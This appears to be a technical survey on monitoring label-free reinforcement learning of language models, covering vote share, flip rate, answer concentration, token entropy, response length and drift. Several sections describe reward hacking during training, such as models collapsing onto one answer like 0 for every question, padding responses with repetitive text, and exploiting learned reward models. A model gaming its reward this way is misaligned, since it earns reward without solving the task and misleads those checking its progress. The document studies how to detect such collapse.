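The mean vote share is 0.66, the mean entropy is 0.82, and the mean flip rate is 0.30. The majority answer is 1 for two of the four questions, so answer concentration is 0.50.

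C and D have the same vote share but different entropy, because C has a single strong rival answer while the other answers to D are scattered. If one rollout switched from 1 to 3, the majority answer to C would change.

Flip rate is the only one of the four that requires several visits to the same question. Lin and colleagues trained on exams of 30 to 500 problems and made 30 or 60 passes through each. At eight questions per step, one pass through 500 problems takes 63 steps, so the "steps" in their window are presumably a question's last five visits. On a large training set, the flip rate may not be available in time. In the 7B run on DAPO by Shafayat and colleagues, accuracy peaked before most questions had come up twice. Computing a flip rate there would have taken extra compute to sample a fixed set of questions repeatedly.

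### Few rollouts inflate the vote share

The measured vote share comes from the largest of several noisy counts, so on average it is higher than the true probability of the model's favorite answer. For a question with two equally likely answers, the true value is 50%, but the average measured vote share is 64% with eight rollouts, 60% with 16 and 55% with 64. The bias is larger when there are more plausible answers. With ten equally likely answers, the true value is 10%, but eight rollouts give 30% on average.

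With eight rollouts, the top answer's vote share also cannot fall below 1/8, or 12.5%. On two of the four problems that He and colleagues measured with 1,024 rollouts, the top answer's share started lower than that, at 6.6% and 11.3%.

The bias almost disappears once one answer dominates. A vote-share curve from a small group therefore starts too high and ends at about the right level, which makes the rise look smaller than it is. A threshold chosen with 64 rollouts also corresponds to a different level of agreement with eight. The fraction of rollout pairs that give the same answer avoids the bias, because its average doesn't depend on the number of rollouts. In the table, this fraction is 9/28 for C and 6/28 for D, so it also distinguishes them.

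Small groups also cause flips. In the earlier example with two answers at 60% and 40%, a vote among nine rollouts picks the less likely one 27% of the time. Two independent votes then disagree 2 × 0.27 × 0.73 = 39% of the time, even if the model hasn't changed. With 64 rollouts, the disagreement rate falls to about 10%. To estimate how much of a flip rate is sampling noise, one can split the rollouts from a single step into two halves and count how often their majority answers differ. The halves are smaller than the full group, so this somewhat overstates the noise.

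### Vote share and correctness before training

Before training, a high vote share is evidence that an answer is right. In *RESTRAIN*, Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) sampled 64 solutions to each DAPO question from two untrained models, Qwen3-4B-Base and OctoThinker Hybrid-8B-Base. They grouped the questions by how many of the 64 solutions gave the most common answer. For both models, that answer was more often correct when more solutions agreed on it, and accuracy dropped sharply when few did.

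At least one of the 64 solutions was correct far more often than the majority answer was. So on many questions the model produced the right answer, but the majority vote selected a different one. When the majority was very small, often none of the solutions was correct.

The majority answer can be wrong even when a fairly large share of samples agree on it. For the experiment described earlier, He and colleagues took 32 questions from DAPO on which the majority answer was wrong but made up more than 40% of 64 samples.

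Agreement becomes a weaker sign of correctness during training, because sharpening raises the vote share of the most common answer whether it is right or wrong. In the toy set of 100 questions from the first section, the most common answer starts with a slightly higher vote share when it is right than when it is wrong, and full sharpening removes this difference.

*RESTRAIN* gives each question a training weight based on its vote share, so questions with little agreement count for less. Yu and colleagues computed these weights once, from the model before training, and froze them so that the model's growing confidence would not feed back into them. These fixed question weights worked better than ones updated during training. Anyone using vote share to judge individual labels should therefore save the values from the starting model.

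Using vote share only to discard questions helped much less. Plain majority-vote training of Qwen3-4B-Base reached an average accuracy of 42.2% on six benchmarks, and training only on questions with high agreement reached 42.8%. The full *RESTRAIN* method reached 51.0%, close to the 51.4% from training with true answers. The frozen weights explain only part of this gain, because *RESTRAIN* also gives weight to minority answers and penalizes every rollout on questions with very little agreement.

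### What saturation means

A run is saturated when its mean vote share is close to 1 and has stopped rising. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) defines the saturation step as the first step at which the mean reward (under majority voting, the mean vote share) reaches 99% of its highest value in the run. That value isn't known until the run is over. The definition would also count a run that levels off at a vote share of 0.6 as saturated. During training, a fixed threshold such as 0.95 is more practical.

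Majority-vote training maximizes the vote share, so the vote share has to rise in any successful run. A rising curve shows little more than that the optimizer works. How saturation relates to accuracy depends on the run.

In some runs, accuracy levels off when the vote share reaches its ceiling. In *From the Inside Out*, Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the 30 problems of AIME 2024. The vote share rose much faster than in a comparison run with true answers and soon reached its ceiling. Accuracy leveled off near step 125 and did not fall. As the previous section described, small training sets often saturate without a drop in accuracy.

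Accuracy stops changing at such a plateau, but it can still be low. In the reported results for this model and exam, majority voting raised accuracy from 7.5% to 22.1%, while training on the same problems with true answers reached 62.7%. If nearly all rollouts agree and 22% are correct, the model has settled on the right answer to about seven of the 30 problems and on wrong answers to the rest. Stopping at saturation would have made little difference to accuracy in this run.

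In other runs, saturation accompanies collapse. When He and colleagues trained Qwen models on the full DAPO set, the mean vote share of the base and instruction-tuned versions reached 1.0 by step 180, while that of the stable versions stayed between 0.3 and 0.6. The reward accuracy of the base model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, was near zero by step 200.

A vote share of 1.0 is a bad sign when training on about 17,000 varied competition problems, because a small model cannot plausibly be certain and correct on nearly all of them by step 180, but it is expected when training on 30 repeated problems. The signal also comes late, since a rule that waited for a vote share of 1.0 would have stopped the Qwen2.5-1.5B run close to its worst checkpoint.

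Saturation can end useful learning even when the reward is correct. Rahman and colleagues trained models on eight mathematics questions with known answers. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302, by which time its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, had risen by 29.7 percentage points. It gained at most another 1.5 points afterward. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55, after a gain of 10.8 points, and never exceeded that level. They argue that fast saturation is a sign that a model is memorizing answers. Their comparison supports this, although the two models also differ in what they learned before reinforcement learning.

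A slower rise in agreement is weak evidence of a better model. If saturation itself caused the loss of accuracy, delaying it should help, and Yang and colleagues tried to delay it by scaling down the updates on questions whose rollouts gave few different answers. Their full method combines this penalty with a better voting procedure. On AIME 2024, it made the vote share rise more slowly and level off well below the plain run, but accuracy increased only from 22.1% to 23.5%. Adding the penalty alone to a confidence-weighted vote lowered accuracy on this exam from 23.1% to 22.1%. Averaged over three exams, the penalty improved all five models they tested, but by only 0.1 to 0.9 points.

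### One answer for every question

Answer concentration separates ordinary convergence from constant-answer collapse. Suppose training continues on the four questions in the table until all rollouts on each question agree. If the majority answers are 12, 1, 3 and 40, answer concentration is 0.25, the lowest possible value for four questions. If the majority answer is 1 on every question, answer concentration is 1. In both cases the vote share is 1, the answer entropy is 0 and the flip rate soon falls to 0.

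The concentration of answers across questions can reveal collapse because different questions usually have different true answers. A model that becomes certain about each question still gives varied answers, while a model that has learned to ignore the questions does not. A healthy concentration depends on the dataset. On the MATH training set, where the correct answer is 1 for 2.4% of questions, a concentration of a few percent is normal. The starting model's concentration is a convenient baseline that requires no labels.

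This kind of collapse can be hard to notice by reading the solutions. Rahman and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B by majority vote on 1,024 science questions. Accuracy rose for a while, then collapsed after 500 steps. They print two rollouts from step 846. In one, the model correctly calculates that a sugar solution of a given strength needs 68.4 grams of sucrose. In the other, it derives the correct formula for the maximum speed of a wheel under a driving torque and friction. Both rollouts then give 0 as the final answer, and both receive the full pseudo-reward because every other rollout also ends in 0.

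In the DAPO run by Shafayat and colleagues, the collapsed model wrote incoherent text, which is easy to notice. Here the reasoning is sound and only the last line is wrong, so a person skimming a few solutions, or a program that scores their fluency, could easily miss the collapse. Counting the final answers would reveal it immediately. But these samples come from almost 350 steps after the collapse, so they don't show when answer concentration would have started to rise.

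Answer concentration is less useful when there are few possible answers. On multiple-choice questions with four options, at least a quarter of the questions must share a majority answer. On yes/no questions, at least half must, and if 70% of the true answers are "yes", a perfect model has a concentration of 0.70. A complete collapse still drives the value to 1, but the early rise is hard to tell from normal variation. For multiple choice, shuffling the options each time a question comes up makes the correct letter random, so a growing preference for one letter has to come from the model.

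Small batches raise the value too. With 16 questions, concentration cannot be below 1/16, and if two questions happen to share a majority answer, it doubles to 1/8. Pooling the majority answers from several steps gives a steadier curve. Errors in extracting answers also distort the value. If the extraction program records every unreadable response as the same empty answer, concentration rises because of a formatting problem. If it treats 1 and 1.0 as different answers, concentration understates a real collapse.

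Low concentration does not prove that training is going well. A model can collapse onto several wrong answers or onto a wrong rule, as described in the previous section, or it can become certain of a different wrong answer to each question.

### Does a falling flip rate predict a fall in accuracy?

Lin and colleagues propose flip rate as an early warning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B by majority vote on four mathematics exams. In their curves, the flip rate rises early in training, while the samples are split among several answers, and falls as one answer becomes dominant. Accuracy drops visibly only after this fall. On MATH-500 the rise lasts longer because agreement forms more gradually.

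One paper uses the term "Correct-Answer Extinction Window" for the early period of training, when correct answers that will later disappear still win some votes. Once a wrong answer has a clear majority, the correct answer rarely recovers. The paper reports that 41.1% of Llama's samples on MATH-500 were correct while flips were frequent, but only 3.3% were correct after the flip rate had fallen.

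That contrast is less informative than it looks. The figures probably come only from questions that the model ended up getting wrong, because Lin and colleagues point to their analysis of those questions when they give the figures. The 3.3% is also hard to reconcile with the 52.1% accuracy they report for the trained model on the whole exam. If they chose the questions because the model's final answers were wrong, the share of correct samples had to be low at the end, whatever the flip rate did. The figures therefore describe how a right answer disappears, but not how often this is happening when the flip rate falls.

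Lin and colleagues call flip rate a "leading indicator", but their evidence is that it changes before accuracy does. They don't report how many steps of warning it gives, how often it falls without a later loss of accuracy, or how well it separates questions that will go wrong from the rest. They also cite this order as causal evidence that controlling flips improves accuracy. But an earlier change need not cause a later one, and all the methods in the runs they cite ended with nearly the same accuracy.

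A fall in the flip rate is likely to cause false alarms, because flips also stop when the model settles on the right answer. If two questions start with their top two answers almost tied, and the model settles on the right answer to one and the wrong answer to the other, their vote shares, entropies and flip rates can follow exactly the same path. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and exam, majority-vote training ended with higher accuracy than the untrained model had. If the flip rate fell in all of these runs, as the description implies, a fall is normal even when training improves accuracy overall.

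The early rise may also be partly an artifact of the windowed formula. A question has no previous majority answers on its first visits, so if missing comparisons count as "no flip", the flip rate starts low and increases until the window is full. With a window of five visits and 30 passes through the data, this could affect the first sixth of a run.

To distinguish harmless from harmful settling, Lin and colleagues permanently flag a question once its flip rate exceeds 0.3, which means at least two changes in the last five visits. In the table, C and D would have the flag. They assume that a question that was never contested is probably settling on the right answer, while a contested one that suddenly becomes stable may have settled on a wrong answer. Both assumptions can fail, since a contested question can end up right and a model can be confidently wrong from the start. They don't report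 how often the flag is correct.

### Three interventions based on flip rate

Lin and colleagues also use flip rate to change the training itself, in a method called TTRL-Guard. It combines three interventions.

Flip-Rate-Aware Reward Scaling gives each question a basic weight of 1 − 0.5 × flip rate, which is 0.70 for C and 0.80 for D. It multiplies that weight by another 0.7 if the question has both a vote share above 0.6 and a flip rate above 0.3. The formula reduces the weight most when flips are frequent, which in effect slows learning while the answer is still unsettled. The abstract describes the opposite, a weight that is reduced when the flip rate declines.

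The final objective of TTRL-Guard multiplies each question's loss by the weight. Multiplying the rewards instead would have no effect under GRPO, because the weight is the same for all rollouts on a question and GRPO divides the rewards by their standard deviation.

The weighting is also inconsistent for uncontested questions. Lin and colleagues lower the weight of a question by 15% if it was never flagged and its average vote share is above 0.6, because the model may be stuck on a wrong answer. Elsewhere, they treat such questions as safely correct and say that training on them continues unchanged.

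Minority-Preserving Sampling gives a small reward to any answer that lost the vote but appeared in at least eight of 32 rollouts. It applies only while the flip rate is above 0.3. The method has no way to identify which minority answers are correct, so it also preserves some wrong ones.

Risk-Conditioned Sparse Updating skips, with probability 0.7, each question that was once contested and now has an average vote share above 0.5. It skips up to a quarter of the questions per step, regardless of whether the answers are right. Questions on which nearly all rollouts agree already contribute little to GRPO training, so most of the effect probably comes from questions with a clear but incomplete majority, whose answer distributions now sharpen more slowly.

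The table gives the average accuracy of a single attempt over the four exams, in percent.

| Training | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 36.3 | 19.3 |
| Majority vote | 24.1 | 42.3 | 57.6 |
| With reward scaling | 27.1 | 44.6 | 58.6 |
| With minority rewards | 27.6 | 44.1 | 59.5 |
| With skipped updates | 26.8 | 43.6 | 59.0 |
| With all three | 29.2 | 45.5 | 59.7 |

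Every intervention improved the average for every model, and the combination did best, beating plain majority voting by 5.1, 3.2 and 2.1 points. For Qwen2.5-7B, about two thirds of the gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 24.1%. Lin and colleagues highlight this 54% relative improvement, which amounts to between two and three more problems solved on a 30-problem exam. Gains on the other three exams were between 1.0 and 1.9 points. The method also reduced the number of questions whose answers changed from right to wrong during training, which a later section covers.

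The extra computation is small. Each step took 3.8% longer for Llama but 29.3% less time for Qwen2.5-7B because of the skipped updates.

Choosing the thresholds is a bigger problem. On MATH-500 with Qwen2.5-7B, changing the flip-rate threshold between 0.10 and 0.50 moved accuracy by up to 2.5 points. The method beat plain majority voting there by only 1.0 point, so a poor threshold could lower accuracy by more than the method raises it. Lin and colleagues warn that settings tuned on one dataset may do worse on another. Comparing settings by accuracy also requires labels.

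The thresholds also depend on the number of votes. Lin and colleagues used 64 per question. If two answers are equally likely, the leading answer's share exceeds 0.6 by chance only about 10% of the time with 64 votes, but 73% of the time with eight. Using the same threshold with eight votes would therefore often misclassify an undecided question as having a clear majority.

These results show that flip rate can help decide how strongly to train on each question, but they are weaker evidence for using it to stop a whole run. Training more slowly on a contested question does little harm if the model later settles on the right answer, but stopping the run whenever flips become rare would also end runs that are still improving.

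## Monitoring entropy, response length and drift from the starting model

Agreement statistics depend only on the final answers. A rollout usually contains hundreds or thousands of tokens before its answer, and the trainer already has the probability the model gave each one. Token entropy, response length and drift summarize this text, so they can reveal repetition or incoherence that vote share misses. They also work for rewards that involve no vote. However, each of them can move in the same direction in an improving run and in a failing one.

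### Formulas and estimates

At each position t of a rollout, the model assigns a probability p(v) to every token v in its vocabulary. The token entropy at that position is

H_t = −Σ p(v) ln p(v)

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is 0 if the next token is certain and 0.69 if two tokens are equally likely. The value to log is the average over all positions in all rollouts.

The sequence log-probability uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote. If p_t is the probability of the token at position t, then

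log π(rollout | question) = Σ ln p_t

The model samples each token with the probability p_t it assigned, so the expected value of −ln p_t at a position is the entropy there. A trainer that stores only the probabilities of the sampled tokens can therefore estimate token entropy by averaging −ln p_t. Single values are noisy, but a step with 64 questions, eight rollouts per question and 1,000 tokens per rollout gives 512,000 values to average.

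This shortcut needs a sampling temperature of 1. Lower temperatures favor probable tokens, which makes the estimate too low. If two tokens have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.33, but sampling at temperature 0.6 gives an average estimate of 0.16.

Drift compares the current model π with the starting model π₀ on the current model's own rollouts:

drift = average of ln [π(rollout | question) / π₀(rollout | question)]

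Measuring drift from the starting model takes one pass of that model over the existing rollouts, with no new sampling. Runs with a KL penalty already make this pass. Most training logs report drift divided by the number of tokens.

The logarithm can be negative for a single token, although the true divergence never is, so the plain average is noisy. Shafayat and colleagues average r − 1 − ln r, where r is the token's probability under the starting model divided by its probability under the current one. Since r averages to 1, adding r − 1 doesn't change the expected result, but it prevents any single value from being negative. If a choice between two tokens has moved from 50/50 to 55/45, this correction reduces the standard deviation of one estimate about 150-fold. After a move to 90/10, the two methods are about equally noisy. The correction therefore helps most early on, while drift is still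 small.

### How each reward fails

He et al. compared five rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and DAPO, tuning the settings separately for each. The last column of the table lists a suggested warning signal for each reward, one that training on the reward does not directly push toward healthy-looking values.

| Reward | Formula for a rollout of T tokens | What happened | Suggested alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
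| Majority vote | 1 if the answer matches the majority, otherwise 0 | Gradual decline | Answer concentration |
| Self-certainty | Average distance of the next-token distribution from uniform | Gradual decline | Answer concentration |
| Sequence probability | p_1 × p_2 × … × p_T | Very short responses | Response length |
| Token entropy | −(1/T) Σ H_t | Repetitive text | Repetition rate |
| Average log-probability | (1/T) Σ ln p_t | Repetitive text | Repetition rate |

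Sequence probability strongly favors short responses. If every token has probability 0.9, a 50-token response gets 194 times the reward of a 100-token response. Better reasoning can rarely make up for this difference. He and colleagues suggest averaging the log-probability over the tokens to remove the bias. But this average is the reward in the last row, which failed in the same comparison because the responses became repetitive.

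Rewarding low average entropy encourages repetition because repeated text is easy to predict. Suppose a response has 500 tokens with an average entropy of 0.5, and the model then appends 500 tokens of repeated text with an average entropy of 0.01. The overall average falls to 0.255, so the reward rises even though the added text is useless. If the reward used total entropy instead, the padding would lower the reward because the total would rise from 250 to 255.

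Zhang, Cheng and Chu (2026), in *When and Why Does Unsupervised RL Succeed in Mathematical Reasoning?*, compared penalties on total and average entropy using Qwen3-8B. Penalizing total entropy raised average accuracy on six test sets from 41.0% to 60.7%, while penalizing average entropy raised it to 55.7%. Penalizing the average can favor padding, as the example shows, although they describe the average as neutral toward length. They also tried a reward that sums the squared token probabilities at each position and adds these sums across the response. Every extra token increases this reward, and predictable tokens increase it more. With this reward, accuracy fell from the start of training on every model they tested.

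Majority voting gives two rollouts with the same answer the same reward, even if one is 200 tokens long and the other is 2,000. It therefore doesn't directly favor short or repetitive text, which is consistent with the slower decline. Token entropy still falls because each update makes all the tokens in the rollouts that match the majority answer more likely.

The formula for self-certainty explains its slow decline only in part. With a vocabulary of V tokens, its value at one position is

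−ln V − (1/V) Σ ln p(v)

Self-certainty depends mostly on the tens of thousands of tokens that the model would almost never write. Suppose two plausible tokens go from equal probability to a ratio of 99 to 1, while the rest of the distribution stays the same. Entropy at that position falls by more than 90%, but with 100,000 tokens in the vocabulary, self-certainty rises by only about 0.00003. The reward therefore puts little direct pressure on the choice between plausible tokens. It doesn't rule out repetition, because repeated text can also make the rest of the vocabulary less likely. In the experiments by He and colleagues, self-certainty was the only confidence reward for which a KL penalty prevented collapse.

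A rewarded quantity is not an independent check on training, because the optimizer improves it whether or not the answers improve. Falling entropy in a run that rewards low entropy is no more informative than a rising vote share in a run that rewards agreement with the majority. Switching to another confidence measure may not help much, because *No Free Lunch* (2025) finds in its theoretical analysis that rewards based on a model's internal signals are partially equivalent. For example, low token entropy is only weak evidence that a run rewarding sequence probability is going well.

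### Why the direction of entropy is ambiguous

Accuracy can rise while entropy is low. He et al. found that majority voting reduced token entropy faster than training with true answers did, during a phase when accuracy was improving in both runs.

A sharp early drop in entropy and response length is also a poor predictor of what will happen later. *Evolving Language Models without Labels* (Zhou, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares plain majority voting with EVOL-RL, which also rewards rollouts whose reasoning differs from the others. EVOL-RL adds a term that keeps token entropy up, and it relaxes a limit on how far one update can raise a token's probability. At first, entropy and response length dropped sharply under both methods on all three training sets, and the accuracy curves were nearly indistinguishable. The majority-vote runs then stayed at low entropy, while entropy, length and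 accuracy all recovered under EVOL-RL.

The low-entropy run, which trained Qwen3-4B-Base on MATH with majority voting, raised the share of AIME 2024 problems solved in a single attempt from 10.0% to 12.1%, but lowered the share solved at least once in 16 attempts from 32.4% to 23.2%. Training with EVOL-RL instead raised both shares, to 20.7% and 47.6%. When Zhou and colleagues trained on the 30 AIME 2024 problems themselves, the majority-voting model solved 16.7% of them with either one attempt or 16. It had apparently settled on the right answer to five problems and never solved the other 25.

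It is less clear whether low entropy causes the stagnation, because the effect of removing EVOL-RL's entropy term differed between training sets. With training on AIME 2024, removing the term reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 17.1% to 6.6%, close to the untrained model's 5.5%. With training on MATH-500, removing it reduced accuracy only from 16.1% to 14.7%.

High token entropy can also be a sign of collapse. In the 7B run on DAPO described in the first section, the collapsed model wrote a few nearly random tokens and then the answer 1. Its token entropy was very high, although its answer entropy was zero. The majority reward depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't penalize incoherent text before it. An alarm that triggers only when token entropy falls would miss this kind of collapse.

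*When Should the Teacher Move?* (Guo, Bi and colleagues, 2026) usefully compares entropy levels, although its training is not label-free. It studies self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate an earlier copy of itself, the teacher. The teacher sees additional feedback, such as a successful attempt at the same question, and the trainer uses true answers to identify successes. The runs in the table differ only in when they update the teacher. The gated method updates it only after the reward has improved and no response is unusually long compared with the average.

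| Teacher update | Subject | Final token entropy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 50 steps | Chemistry | 0.53 | 0.0% |
| Every 50 steps | Biology | 0.00 | 0.0% |
| Continuous average | Chemistry | 3.02 | 71.3% |
| Continuous average | Biology | 3.52 | 47.1% |
| Gated | Chemistry | 0.78 | 80.6% |
| Gated | Biology | 0.20 | 48.5% |

No entropy threshold would separate the collapsed models from the others in both subjects. The collapsed chemistry model ended with higher entropy than the best biology model. The runs with by far the highest entropy were mediocre on chemistry and nearly the best on biology.

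### Starting entropy and groups of tokens

Entropy before training might still help predict how long a run can last. He and colleagues found that base models had higher initial entropy than their fine-tuned versions and collapsed sooner. However, they compared only two pairs of models, and fine-tuning also changes what a model can solve. In *No Free Lunch*, training on internal signals improved base models considerably at first but did little for instruction-tuned models, perhaps because the instruction-tuned models' answers were already sharper. Fine-tuning doesn't guarantee stability, since Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct got worse from the start under all five label-free rewards that Zhang and colleagues tried.

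He and colleagues also discuss an earlier explanation of why accuracy rises and then falls. It holds that models first improve by learning the expected answer format, then lose accuracy because training suppresses high-entropy transitional words that support reasoning. They object that base models have the highest entropy and still perform worst. This objection is not decisive, because the explanation concerns the entropy a model loses during training, and high starting entropy shows only how much the model can lose.

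Measuring entropy separately for different kinds of tokens could reveal opposite changes that an overall average hides. Suppose 80% of tokens are routine, with an entropy of 0.05, 15% are connecting words with an entropy of 0.5, and 5% are words expressing doubt, with an entropy of 2.0. The average is 0.215. If entropy falls to 0.5 at the words expressing doubt and rises to 0.144 at the routine tokens, the average stays the same, even though the model's predictions have narrowed to fewer alternatives at the first and become less certain at the second, which include steps of arithmetic.

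Zhang and colleagues found groups much like these. Every five training steps, they recorded the entropy of each token in the model's responses to validation problems. They sorted the curves into three clusters by shape. The low-entropy cluster contained mostly digits, operators and formatting. The middle cluster had words such as "Let", "So" and "Therefore", and the high-entropy cluster had "perhaps", "maybe" and "suppose". "Wait" at the start of a sentence fell in the middle cluster, while "wait" inside a sentence fell in the high one.

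They next treated the average entropies of the three groups as coordinates and measured the volume that each run covered. Runs failed at both extremes. Qwen3-8B with the squared-probability reward covered a volume of 0.006, while Llama-3.1-8B with the total-entropy reward covered 8.125. Successful runs stayed within a compact region between the two. This supports the view that entropy can be too low or too high, but the measure can't be used as an alarm, because the two extreme cases differ in both model and reward and the paper gives no volume at which a run becomes unsafe.

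The measurements also end too early to test whether entropy could warn of collapse. Zhang and colleagues cut off each successful run at its accuracy peak, which they located with labels, so their curves omit the decline that an alarm would have to detect. Before the peak, the cluster averages stayed nearly flat for most of training. Logging the entropy of a fixed list of words, such as "but", "maybe" and "wait", would extend the curves past the peak with little effort.

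### Response length

Majority voting can shorten responses even though its reward ignores length. A rollout that reaches the length cap before giving an answer cannot match the majority, so training favors finishing early. Zhou and colleagues' training objective may add to this because it divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Each token in a winning 200-token rollout therefore gets ten times the weight of a token in a winning 2,000-token rollout. In their majority-vote runs, responses became short early and stayed short, which they interpret as a loss of reasoning complexity. Under EVOL-RL, responses lengthened and accuracy improved at the same time.

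But accuracy can also improve substantially as responses get shorter. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with a reward of −T/T_max, where T is the response length and T_max is the length cap. This reward depends on neither the answer nor the model's confidence. Average accuracy on the six test sets still rose from 41.0% to 63.1%, slightly above the 62.6% from training with true answers.

The model probably didn't learn much mathematics from training with the penalty. Responses were capped at about 4,000 tokens, and a response cut off at the cap usually has no final answer and counts as wrong. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the penalty helped by getting the model to finish in time, and their other results support this. With the original cap, the untrained model solved 53.4% of problems at least once in five attempts. Doubling the cap without any training raised this to 67.5%, a gain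 of 14.1 points, which is most of the 18.1-point gain from training with the penalty under the original cap (to 71.5%).

They also used labels to select the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy, because all their label-free runs eventually collapsed. The 63.1% is what shortening had achieved by that checkpoint, which a user without labels would have had to find some other way. A drop in response length would not have identified it, since responses were presumably getting shorter throughout the improvement.

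A sudden increase in length is a clearer sign of trouble. In one of the self-distillation runs by Guo and colleagues, which updated the teacher every two steps, the mean response length jumped from 2,555 tokens at step 87 to 6,690 at step 88, then stayed near the cap of 8,192. If the responses that didn't reach the cap kept their old average length, almost three quarters of the responses at step 88 must have reached it. Accuracy was tested only at step 100, when it was 22.5%, compared with 60% to 75% for runs that updated the teacher less often. It is therefore unknown whether accuracy fell before, during or after the jump.

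Guo and colleagues tracked the ratio of the longest response to the mean length. It gave some warning, starting to grow about 12 steps before the jump. But it had also given false alarms much earlier, when only one to three of 64 responses reached the cap and the mean stayed low. With a mean of 2,000 tokens, a single response at the cap pushes the ratio above 4.

The ratio can also look normal once the problem is severe. The longest response cannot exceed the cap, so the ratio falls toward 1 as the mean approaches the cap. At step 88 the ratio could have been at most about 1.2, well below the limit of 3.2 that Guo and colleagues set for teacher updates. They do not present 3.2 as a threshold for detecting collapse. An alarm based on the ratio would also need to use the ratio's recent values or the mean length.

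### Truncation, repetition and unreadable answers

Three measurements that take little compute make a change in response length easier to interpret. The first is the truncation rate, which is the share of rollouts that reach the length cap. The second is the repetition rate, which can be defined as the share of ten-token sequences in a response that appeared earlier in it. For example, a response that consists of a 20-token phrase repeated 50 times has a repetition rate of 98%. The third is the share of rollouts from which the program cannot extract an answer.

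If responses get shorter while truncation and unreadable answers decline, the model may be finishing more of its solutions, as in the length-penalty run. Once almost every rollout finishes, further shortening can no longer help in this way and is more suspicious. Longer responses with little repetition may contain useful reasoning, as in the recovery under EVOL-RL. If repetition and truncation rise along with length, the text is more likely to be degenerating.

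The share of unreadable answers also affects the vote. Shafayat and colleagues leave unreadable rollouts out of the vote and discard a question if none of its rollouts has a readable answer. If only eight of 32 rollouts have a readable answer and six of those agree, the vote share is 75% among the readable rollouts but 19% among all rollouts. A run could therefore appear to be reaching agreement while fewer and fewer of its rollouts are readable.

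None of these measurements would detect the collapse that Rahman and colleagues documented, in which the solutions were coherent and looked normal but all ended in the answer 0. Detecting it still requires measuring answer concentration.

### What a jump in drift shows

A jump in drift means the model has started to write text that the starting model would rarely have produced. In the 7B run on DAPO, drift per token rose sharply when accuracy began to fall. Incoherent text raises drift sharply because each strange token adds a lot to the total. A token with a probability of 0.01 under the current model and 0.000001 under the starting model adds ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2.

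Shafayat and colleagues also trained the same model on the easiest third of DAPO, judged by how often the untrained model solved each problem. Accuracy on held-out exams did not fall over three passes through the data. Token entropy did not surge, and drift stayed well below its level in the full DAPO run, though slightly above its level when training with true answers. This comparison makes a jump more credible as a sign of this kind of collapse. It is weaker evidence that a jump gives early warning, because drift and accuracy changed at about the same time.

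Low drift doesn't rule out collapse, because a model that gives the same answer to every question could still drift less per token, on average, than a healthy one. Suppose a model still writes 500 tokens of sound reasoning but now always ends with the answer 0. If the starting model would have given that answer once in a million attempts, the drift of the whole response is ln 1,000,000 = 13.8, or 0.028 per token. That is about half the 0.057 that He and colleagues measured in their stable run on 32 questions. Logging drift separately for the tokens of the final answer would make such a collapse much easier to see.

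### Why no drift threshold works everywhere

The idea of limiting drift comes from research on learned reward models. These networks predict which responses people prefer, and developers use them to train language models with reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied what happens when training exploits such a network's errors. They used one reward model as the "gold" standard in place of human judges and optimized language models against imperfect proxies for it. As drift increased, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept improving.

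*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the fitted curve as

R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

where R is the gold score, d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants fitted to the data. The curve also described methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, with half the error of a quadratic fit. Setting its derivative to zero puts the peak at a KL divergence of

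e^(2(α/β − 1))

The peak is at 7.4 if α/β is 2 and at 54.6 if α/β is 3, so a modest change in the constants can move the best stopping point by a factor of seven. The constants depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data used to train it. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also treats the location of the peak as a function of the number of human comparisons used to train the proxy.

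Gao and colleagues found that larger and smaller language models reached their highest gold score at a similar KL divergence when trained against the same kind of proxy. A KL threshold might therefore carry over from one model to another, but only if the reward stays the same. In label-free training, the reward comes from the model itself, so changing the model also changes the reward. The reward also keeps changing during training, which the fitted curve does not account for.

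Penalizing drift has had little success in either setting, apart from the self-certainty runs mentioned above. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given drift without measurably improving the gold score. In the majority-vote runs by He and colleagues, a KL penalty delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

Differences in measurement make it even harder to reuse a threshold from another run. If responses are 1,000 tokens long, mistaking a per-token limit for a per-response limit makes it wrong by a factor of 1,000. Some logs also record divergence from a recent copy of the model, which can stay small while the model moves far from where it started. In the self-distillation runs, mean divergence from the teacher was lower in the run whose response length exploded (0.031) than in a run that reached 67% accuracy (0.085). For drift from the starting model, the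 safest comparison is with earlier steps of the same run, using the same questions, sampling temperature and estimator.

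## Measuring self-consistency on held-out unlabeled questions

The signals covered so far come from rollouts on the training questions. A model can reach full agreement on those questions by memorizing one answer to each, after which the vote share stays at its maximum even if the model changes in other ways. In the run on 32 DAPO questions by He and colleagues, agreement soon approached 100%. Measuring agreement on questions the model never trains on avoids this problem. These questions don't need correct answers attached, and the model's answers to them can change only as a side effect of training on other questions.

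### When unseen questions add information

Training on a question once hardly makes a model memorize its answer. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own gradient. With 64 to 128 questions per batch, the share was 0.09% to 0.38% on two Qwen3 models. On a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with 64 questions per batch, it was 0.83%. The other questions in the batch caused almost all of the change. But the measurement covers only single updates, and Wilson and colleagues warn that errors may accumulate when training repeats the same questions.

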